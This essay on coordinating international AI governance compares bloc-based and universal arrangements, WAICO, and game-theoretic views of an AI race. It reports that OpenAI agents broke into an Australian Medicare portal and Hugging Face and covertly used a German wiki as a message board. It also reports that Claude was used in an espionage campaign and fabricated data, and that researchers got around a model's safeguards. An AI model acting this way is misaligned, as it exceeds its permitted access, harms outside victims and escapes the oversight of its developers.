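# Coordinating international rules on AI misuse and safety risks: blocs of like-minded states or arrangements open to all

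## What are bloc-based and universal arrangements for AI risk?

International coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) covers the treaties, declarations, standards and shared institutions through which governments try to manage AI systems whose effects cross borders. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes how governments, companies and international organizations have adopted hundreds of guides and frameworks, yet only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most important ones.

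Governments and researchers who want more coordination disagree about where to start. Some want a group of like-minded states to agree on rules first and bring others in later. Others want to start in a forum open to every state, because an AI system built outside the group can still harm people inside it.

### Three kinds of risk

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as when a criminal has a model write the code for an attack on a hospital network in another country. A safety failure is harm from an AI system that acts in ways neither its developer nor its user intended. For example, a company might tell an AI agent to probe the company's own computers for weaknesses, and the agent might go on to break into another company's computers.

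Official texts often blur the distinction between misuse and safety risks. The declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, as Natorski quotes it, used "safety risks" for dangers in cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, many of which start with a human attacker.

A supply shock is the sudden loss of chips, materials, computing services or model access that other countries depend on, even though the AI system itself may still work well. According to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*, on 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls (national rules that forbid selling listed goods, services or technology abroad or require a license to do so) to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic said it had to restrict access for foreign nationals. A foreign firm that had built its product on either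 model would have faced a supply shock, whatever the government's reasons.

A measure that one government sees as a precaution against misuse can be a supply shock for another. Open-weight models have the opposite trade-off because their developers publish the trained parameters, which anyone can download and run. A government cannot easily cut off a foreign user who has a copy, but it also cannot easily take a copy back from a criminal.

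### Two kinds of arrangement

In a bloc-based arrangement, a limited group of states agrees on rules and makes entry conditional on shared values, alliance or capability. One example is the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which a group of mostly advanced economies launched in 2020. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, note that its founders defined it by human rights and shared democratic values, so a state joins because it already holds those commitments. The Council of Europe's AI convention is also bloc-based, as would be the coalition around the G7 (seven large advanced economies) that some researchers propose.

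A universal arrangement is a set of rules or a forum that any sovereign state may join, such as the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The word "multilateral" can describe either kind of arrangement. Natorski uses the classic definition of multilateralism as coordination among three or more states under general principles of conduct. Both the G7 and the UN meet that definition.

### Four features of an arrangement

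Arrangements for AI risk have at least four features that can vary separately, but debates tend to treat the choice as one between a small group with strict, binding rules and a large group with loose, voluntary ones.

- **Who may join.** The entry rule may ask for shared values, an alliance, technical capability, a place in a region, or nothing beyond being a state.
- **How demanding the rules are.** This is the distance between what the rules require and what members would have done anyway. A promise to meet once a year requires almost nothing. A duty to test every frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) before release requires a lot, though only from the few states whose companies build such models. The same goes for a duty to report large training runs, which regulators can define by compute: the computing power used, often counted in floating-point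 operations (FLOP).
- **Whether the rules bind.** Lawyers distinguish hard law, which creates legal obligations, from soft law, such as declarations and recommendations. Legal force is also not the only thing that can hold an agreement together. In a self-enforcing agreement no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, so it can last without a court behind it.
- **Whether anyone checks compliance.** Verification is the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement. A treaty can bind its members and provide no way to catch a cheat.

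Checking that states follow the rules matters especially when a state can gain by free-riding, which means enjoying the protection that others' restraint provides without restraining itself. It matters even more in a weakest-link problem, where everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant. Some arrangements make it easier to get members to comply by offering a members-only benefit, such as access to chips, that the group can withhold from outsiders.

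Existing instruments combine membership rules and legal force in ways that fit neither the bloc-based nor the universal package. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on AI ethics is soft law open to all states. The Council of Europe convention is a treaty that screens prospective members by their values. The Bletchley Declaration came from a summit with a limited guest list and is not binding.

Even if UN texts are weak, that supports a smaller group only if broad membership caused the weakness. It may have, since more governments have to agree on the wording, but that claim about bargaining needs its own evidence.

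Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* treats the distribution of votes and the voting rule as structural choices separate from membership and scope. An organization open to all states can still give some members far more votes than others.

### An open door and the states that walk through it

An arrangement can be open to all states without all of them joining. One example is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025 and will host in Shanghai. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that 29 states signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Eight more soon followed. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that any state can join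 and lists the 37 that had: 16 in Asia (where it counts Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean and three in Europe. The United States, Japan, India and every member of the European Union are missing from the list.

Hárs (2026), in *WAICO emerges*, suggests several reasons. China's president presented the organization as a way to promote inclusion of the Global South, which may have led richer states to think it was not meant for them. The EU already had its own AI law, which took a different approach. In Hárs's view, India stayed away partly because Pakistan was joining. India is a middle power (a state with real diplomatic or economic weight that is neither the United States nor China) and had other options. In February 2026 it joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on trusted supply chains for chips and minerals, according to Financial Express. None of these reasons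 concerns the formal entry rule.

WAICO's 37 members make up about 19 percent of the 197 states SESEC counts. SESEC also cites a Chinese estimate that they account for nearly half of the world's population and territory. For risks from frontier models, a better measure of WAICO's reach would be the share of leading developers under its members' jurisdiction. By that measure, the absence of the United States matters more than how many smaller states sign.

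Signing is also only a first step towards being bound by the agreement. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) described China as the first of the then 38 founding members to approve it.

### A map of fifteen instruments

In a June 2026 draft, Guey and colleagues used public documents to code fifteen international AI instruments and institutions. They recorded each one's conditions for entry and rated how broad those conditions were, from 0 (a club) to 1 (universal). They also scored each one's formalization from 0 to 5, giving points for a published charter, a permanent secretariat, its own budget, voting rules and a clear list of members.

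Their last measure, orientation, concerns what the instrument is for. The coders scored how much emphasis each founding text places on several families of principles, at 0, 0.5 or 1 each, and combined five of them:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The EU AI Act scores −2.0, the lowest possible value, which a text can get only with full marks for rights and safety and zero for the other three families. The highest possible value is +3, because the formula adds three terms and subtracts two. A text that fully stressed all five families would therefore score +1, so zero is not quite the neutral point.

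Four other rows give a sense of the spread.

| Instrument | Entry | Breadth | Orientation | Formalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI | Screened by values | 0.50 | −1.0 | 4 |
| BRICS statement on AI governance | Club | 0.40 | +2.0 | 1 |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | Open to all states | 1.00 | 0.0 | 3 |
| WAICO, as proposed | Open to all states | 1.00 | +2.0 | 1 |

GPAI admits only members that meet a values test, and its founding text gives more weight to rights and safety than to other themes. BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, Russia, Brazil and India, has slightly narrower membership than GPAI and is far on the opposite side in orientation. The UN bodies admit all states and score zero on orientation, which Guey and colleagues attribute to their pairing of a development agenda with human rights. WAICO combines the UN's open membership with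 the orientation of the BRICS statement. The only other case in the set with this combination is China's 2023 initiative, a declaration that WAICO is meant to turn into an organization.

Bodies that screen members by values lean towards rights and safety. All four (GPAI, the G7's Hiroshima process, the Council of Europe convention and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes) score between −1.0 and −1.5. The four open to all states score between 0 and +2.0. Small membership alone predicts very little, since the scores of clubs and regional instruments range from −2.0 to +2.0.

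This finding deserves some weight, but less than the neat separation suggests. Two of the four open cases are WAICO and its Chinese precursor, and without them the open side consists of UNESCO at +1.0 and the UN bodies at zero. The method also produces part of the pattern, because Guey and colleagues read both the entry conditions and the orientation from founding texts, and a text that makes human rights a condition of entry will naturally score high on rights. The finding is probably right as a description of how these bodies present themselves, but it is weak evidence that a values test causes a body to care about safety, and no evidence about whether it reduces any risk.

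Guey and colleagues selected a small sample of prominent cases from four camps, out of a population that earlier researchers put at more than a hundred bodies. They did not code the most obvious omission, the UN's telecommunication agency, but argue that it would score close to the other UN bodies. The scores are judgements, and the team reports no test of whether a second team of coders would reach the same ones. They also give no formula for breadth. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and their subject is a Chinese government project, which is a reason to check the scores carefully. Readers can do so because the team published its data.

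The draft came out before the signing in July, when WAICO had no members, so its breadth score of 1.00 reflects only a proposed entry rule. Its formalization score of 1 is also out of date. SESEC reports that the founding agreement provides for a council that takes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. The study also predicted that WAICO's members would mostly be developing countries absent from the Western-led bodies, and that has held up so far.

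The map really covers only the first of the four features of an arrangement. Formalization measures institutional structure, and a body could have a charter, a budget and a secretariat and still require nothing difficult of its members. No column records how demanding the rules are or whether anyone checks compliance.

### A field without a top

Political scientists call a field like this a regime complex, meaning that several bodies with overlapping rules and memberships deal with the same issue and none has authority over the others. A government that dislikes one body's rules can therefore turn to another body or found a new one.

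Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that AI governance fits the description. Guey and colleagues see WAICO as a case of dissatisfied states building a new institution to contest the terms of the old ones. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) accepts the description only for commercial AI, where standards bodies, the EU AI Act and corporate ethics boards overlap. In its account, strategic AI is divided between opposed security blocs, such as NATO and China's military programmes, which pursue incompatible goals and have too little direct contact to build the trust that common rules need.

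That objection seems fair for weapons programmes, but it is harder to apply to frontier models, which can be both commercial products and security concerns. Claude Fable 5, for example, was a commercial model when the US government put it under export controls.

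## How do AI misuse, safety failures and supply shocks cross borders?

How many states an agreement needs depends partly on where a harm can start. A few governments could do most of the prevention if the harm can start only where companies build frontier models, but a harm that can start in any country can still come from those outside the agreement. Supply shocks are different because governments often cause them on purpose.

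### Misuse

Most people use a frontier model by sending requests over the internet to servers that the developer runs or rents. If someone misuses the model, the user, the developer, the servers and the victim may be in four different countries. The developer can look for suspicious requests and close accounts, and its own government can order it to do so. The victim's government usually cannot, unless the developer wants to keep doing business there.

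Once people download an open-weight model, its developer cannot see their requests or recall the copies, and users can retrain the model to refuse less. Open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by some months, so a capability that a company can restrict today may soon be available to download for free.

The best-known documented case involved a hosted model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used the company's Claude model to break into other organizations' computers and steal data. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, named the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organizations, including major technology companies, financial institutions and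 government agencies in several countries. Anthropic did not name the targets or list the countries, and it confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins.

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so if its attribution is right, its country restriction had failed to keep the group out. Its monitoring worked better, and the company closed the accounts, told the affected organizations and contacted the authorities. Anthropic could not have done any of this if the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines.

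Outside experts mostly questioned Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) collected their doubts. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, did not believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. The researcher Kevin Beaumont thought the attackers had invented nothing new. Critics also complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that security teams normally share, such as network addresses, so others could not search their own systems for the same intruder.

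Anthropic's own report partly supports the sceptics. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made up data, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic also first claimed that the attack made thousands of requests per second, then had to correct this to thousands in total, often several per second.

These objections weaken the claim that AI ran an espionage campaign nearly alone. They cast less doubt on the claim that matters for coordination, that a group in one country used a company's service in a second country against organizations in others. But Anthropic is the only source for the attribution to China and the number of targets. It held the logs, so governments of the target countries had to rely on what it chose to tell them.

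### Safety failures

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. An agent with internet access can reach a server in Canberra about as easily as one in California, so it can get into a foreign government's computers without anyone having chosen that country as a target.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files as well as public ones. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI told the government that its review found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

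The dates below are in Australian Eastern time. The breach took place early on 19 June in that time zone, when it was still 18 June in the United States, so some accounts give the earlier date.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves files from the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
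| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of it | 92 |
| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney | 109 |

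Most of the delay came before OpenAI emailed the Australian government. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice what its agent had done, and then at least four more to tell anyone in Australia. The government took another nine days to get the news to the people who coordinate its response, partly because OpenAI had written to an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September.

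The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, opened his evidence at the October hearing with an apology. He said the delay occurred because the company wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. This is probably the most important thing he said, because a reporting system that relies on victims to notice breaches might have missed the case.

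Australia required organizations that suffer an intrusion to report it, but placed no such duty on the company whose AI system carries one out. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) mentions new laws that require firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that telling the victim was at their own discretion, and that both said they would welcome a law.

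If a 72-hour reporting deadline had run from when OpenAI recorded the incident, Australia would have been told by 15 August, at least 26 days earlier than it was. The deadline would not have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI recorded the incident. For that, a law would have to require developers to monitor what their agents do during training and testing, which is much more demanding than reporting an incident by email. A duty to test models before release would not have helped, because this agent was internal and OpenAI had not released it.

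The Australian government has promised to fill the gap but has not yet done so. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and told reporters that they included mandatory reporting by AI companies. However, the third recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no duty and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce an AI bill in 2027, along with a regulator that could fine companies.

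Even a good Australian law would mainly ensure that the Australian government hears about Australian incidents. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. Each organization's government could pass its own reporting law, though a small country may struggle to enforce one against a foreign company. States could instead agree that a developer's home government will pass warnings on to other governments. The AI-incident channel that the United States announced with China in September 2026 would connect only those two countries.

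OpenAI discovered the Australian breach because of another one. In July 2026, several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where AI researchers share their work. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, says OpenAI was testing the models' maximum cyber capability at the time. Hugging Face itself disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It then reviewed old training and test runs and found the Australian cases.

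After the Hugging Face incident, Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, told SBS News that "we're relying on the goodwill of OpenAI to tell us what's happening". The Medicare breach had happened a month earlier, but Walsh did not know about it, and OpenAI says it did not know either.

A German case followed the same pattern with lower stakes. OpenAI agents took over a wiki, a website that its users edit together, and used it as a message board. OpenAI confirmed this in September, after Reuters had reported it (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). The company had kept quiet about it for weeks, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026). CTech reports that OpenAI conceded there is no established standard for what a developer should disclose when a model behaves in unintended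 ways.

All three incidents involve one developer, and two of them came to light through its own review or a news report, so it is hard to estimate how common such incidents are. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it knew of no such case involving the country's government websites. Developers that have searched their records less thoroughly would also report no known cases.

### Supply shocks

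AI developers depend on a few suppliers for several inputs. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group, 2021) estimated that Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips in 2019. New plants elsewhere have reduced that share somewhat. Three companies (SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States) make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. The International Energy Agency put China's share of refining for rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts, at about 91 percent in 2025.

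With so few suppliers, a shock can happen unintentionally, for example through an earthquake in Taiwan. Memory chips became scarce and expensive from late 2025 mainly because AI data centres were buying so many of them. But the most disruptive shocks of 2025 and 2026 began with government orders.

In April 2025, after the United States had raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. It issued the licences slowly, and foreign carmakers ran short within weeks. Ford shut a plant in Chicago for a week in May.

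On 9 October China's commerce ministry announced much broader controls. Companies outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to ship certain goods between foreign countries if listed Chinese materials made up at least 0.1 percent of the goods' value. The ministry also planned to decide case by case on licence applications for materials used in advanced chips and in AI research with potential military uses. After the US and Chinese presidents met on 30 October, the ministry suspended the October package for a year, before its main provisions had taken effect, but kept the April licence requirements. AI developers therefore faced the threat of a shortage more than an actual one, and the damage was mostly in car factories.

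The Nexperia dispute also disrupted car production. Nexperia is a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, Wingtech, and it makes cheap, simple chips that almost every car contains. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order under a 1952 emergency law that let it block the company's major decisions, because it feared Wingtech would move technology and production out of Europe. On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese operation from exporting. Nexperia makes most of its wafers (the discs from which manufacturers cut chips) in Europe but sends about 70 percent of its European output to China for packaging, so the chips stopped reaching customers. Honda halted a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada. China began to allow exports again in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, but the company's European and Chinese operations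 remained in dispute.

Two governments caused that shock, and each described its own action as defensive. Most of the factories that lost production were in countries outside the dispute. Neither the chips nor the dispute had much to do with AI, but advanced chips also pass through specialized plants in several countries, and a similar government order could interrupt their supply.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic is the clearest case of a shock to the models themselves. Accounts of its scope differ. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an instruction to suspend access by "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter itself. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic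 to apply for a licence before any export or transfer of the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

Legally, Lutnick imposed a licence requirement, which worked as a ban while nobody had a licence. "Foreign person" is also narrower than "foreign national". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that "foreign person" in US export rules excludes foreign citizens who are lawful residents of the United States but includes companies incorporated abroad.

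Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. Willison (2026), a programmer who was sending Fable 5 a test message about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 pm.

Access was restored in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and ordinary users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. The interruption lasted just under three weeks, and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so most foreign customers could switch to a weaker model. It was a mild supply shock, but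 it showed how quickly one could occur.

The order's stated purpose was to prevent misuse. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials feared the models could be diverted to military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around the model's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic claims that every other model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could produce the same demonstration.

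Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. But if it is correct, the order took the model away from customers in allied countries and left the capability in question available from a Chinese developer. Commerce also seems to have acted without much consultation. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of Commerce's export control bureau told Congress the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

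R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, and that software has none. That seems right for open-weight models, but a hosted model has a chokepoint at the developer's servers. Anthropic shut off access there within five hours, but it could not block some users while still serving others. This is worse for foreign customers, because a government that wants to stop a few dangerous users may have to cut off everyone.

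It is unclear whether Washington could lawfully issue such an order again. The order was the first known US export control on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to let the department control such use. One customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. Informal pressure may be enough anyway. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

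Governments impose many supply shocks deliberately, so remedies for misuse and safety failures do not work well against them. OpenAI did not want its agent inside the Medicare portal, so it stood to gain from a rule that helps it find and report such cases. A government that withholds magnets or model access has usually decided that the leverage or protection is worth the disruption. Warning systems add little because the victims notice at once. Importers would benefit more from a second supplier or a promise of notice before supplies are cut. An agreement against misuse can even make supply shocks more likely if its members enforce it by denying chips or models to outsiders.

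### Which harms are global?

Most of the supply shocks above began between two countries. China aimed its rare-earth licences largely at the United States, and the Nexperia dispute was between China and the Netherlands. The damage then spread through supply chains to other countries, but only to those that bought the affected goods. The Anthropic order is an exception, because one government's decision reached users everywhere on the same evening. A few exporting states control the most direct remedy for all of these shocks, and a large forum without them could not provide it.

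A safety failure can have victims in any country, but the known cases so far have started with a few developers. A rule on how OpenAI and Anthropic supervise their agents would protect Australia even if only the United States adopted it. Warnings about a failure, however, have to reach every country with an affected organization. Preventing failures and warning victims are separate problems that may call for agreements of different sizes.

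Misuse for cyberattacks lies somewhere in between. As long as the strongest models run only on their developers' servers, the developers' home governments can do a lot to limit it. Once an open-weight model of similar ability exists, an attacker in any country can use it. Unlike the GTG-1002 case, this is a global weakest-link problem, because one state that lets its companies publish such a model can undo the restraint of the others.

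An engineered pathogen would be the most clearly global harm, since a contagious disease can spread to any country, whether or not it has signed an agreement. The evidence that AI systems make such a pathogen more likely is much weaker than the evidence on cyberattacks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants then tried laboratory tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. About 5 percent of the group with models completed the core sequence, compared with about 7 percent of the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

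The models may still have helped a little. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a pooled estimate made after the fact suggested that they were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. Too few people finished the whole sequence for the trial to reliably detect a moderate effect.

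The result covers beginners who used mid-2025 models. It is weak evidence about trained biologists, for whom practical skill is less of an obstacle, or about the more capable models of 2026. The argument for worldwide rules on biological misuse currently depends mostly on how bad a pandemic would be, and no one has yet shown in a laboratory that a language model enables a novice to start one.

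## Is international coordination on AI risks worth having?

A government that accepts common rules gives up some freedom to write its own, and its companies may lose ground to competitors elsewhere. Common rules are worth these drawbacks only if they prevent harm that separate national rules would miss, or prevent the same harm with fewer resources.

### What governments could gain

National regulators mostly count harm at home. Suppose a safety test costs a developer $10 million and prevents, on average, $4 million of harm in the developer's own country and $20 million abroad. A regulator who counts only domestic harm would not require the test, even though it prevents $24 million of harm in total. Countries can all be better off if each requires some tests that mainly protect the others.

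The technology investor David Sacks thinks that liability law already makes developers pay for agents that misbehave, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The column replies that customers had little reason to punish OpenAI for the Hugging Face attack, because the agents harmed an outsider, and that a court can act only after the damage. Liability is weaker still across a border. Australia, for example, could not have sued over the Medicare breach before learning of it from OpenAI.

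Competition gives developers a reason to cut safety work even when they would rather not. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that it is faster and easier to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people at most intellectual work) without regard for safety. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall that before the first atomic test the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race would accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. A rule that applies to all the leading developers reduces the reward for skipping safety tests.

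Governments could also learn from each other's incidents. If developers reported cases like the Medicare breach in a common format, others could look for the same pattern in their own systems, and nobody would have to slow down. The main drawback is that a detailed report may also help attackers, so reports would have to omit some details until the victims have fixed the weakness.

Finally, a company that sells in 30 countries saves money if one test report satisfies all of them. This is only a limited argument for common rules, because governments can achieve most of the saving by recognizing each other's tests, and a common rule can be cheap to comply with simply because it requires very little.

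### The developers' case

On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (reprinted in full by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories warned that AI systems may soon automate AI research, and that each company and country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing all the leading developers together. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they want these tools in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary, but they did not ask for one now.

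OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. By the first evening, about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. Senior researchers signed at higher rates, according to thezvi. Most employees did not sign, though many may never have considered it.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called for slower progress now. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack showed what a swarm of badly behaved agents would do. He worried that such a swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

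Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators get employee-like access to every frontier developer. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would have to help, because competition law may forbid such a deal.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

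Only the second and third steps would slow anyone down, and Anthropic did not offer to take them alone. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Washington and Beijing both reacted coldly.

The claim that no developer can slow down alone is too strong if taken literally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused its own model training without any agreement. But a short pause after an embarrassing incident hurts a developer much less than falling behind for a year. The claim is plausible for long slowdowns, although the evidence for it is mostly the developers' own word.

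Sceptics point to Anthropic's financial interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that Amodei is sincere but notes that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. In Karpf's view, Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had raised a similar suspicion in June, when Anthropic called for a pause mechanism days after it had reportedly filed for a listing.

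These motives are a good reason to distrust the details of a plan that Anthropic wrote, but a weaker reason to doubt that competition discourages caution, which Karpf himself accepts. By contrast, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thought the July letter played down the danger.

### Two games with different remedies

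According to *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), from the American research organization RAND, Axios called the developers' situation a prisoner's dilemma, a game that RAND researchers developed in the 1950s. Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose to restrain their AI developers or to race. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
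|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both restrained.

The countries need enforcement, because each would still gain by breaking a promise. A penalty of more than 1 point for racing makes restraint the better choice in both columns. If a country can sometimes cheat without getting caught, the penalty has to be larger. A 2-point penalty, for example, works only if a country that cheats expects to get caught more than half the time.

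Countries that deal with each other repeatedly can also punish each other without a court. *To regulate or not* (2019), which models an AI race, includes players who take precautions in the first round and then copy the other side's last move. But this kind of retaliation requires another round, so a country that gains a decisive lead by cheating once may never face it.

Now suppose a race is so dangerous that each country would prefer mutual restraint even to racing while the others hold back. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

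| Assurance game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A's best choice now depends on what it expects from B. If B restrains with probability *p*, restraint gives A an average of 4*p*, and racing gives it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3.

So A may need only good evidence that B is restraining its developers. Inspections could be enough without any penalty. Reducing what A loses if its trust is misplaced also helps. If a country that restrains alone got 1 point instead of 0, A would need to be only 50 percent confident in B.

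Mutual racing is still stable in this game. Two countries that both prefer restraint can end up racing because neither trusts the other.

### Which game are states playing?

Most people who say "if we don't build it, China will" have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. A RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon also uses the term in its title, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything) is a trust dilemma, their name for an assurance game. They reason that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it could start a war between great powers or end in a loss of control, so a state that wants to survive should prefer mutual restraint. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August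 2026 post, also rejects the prisoner's dilemma label.

Root's (2026) RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, partly supports the case for coordination. He finds that including shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse, in his analysis could create conditions for cooperation.

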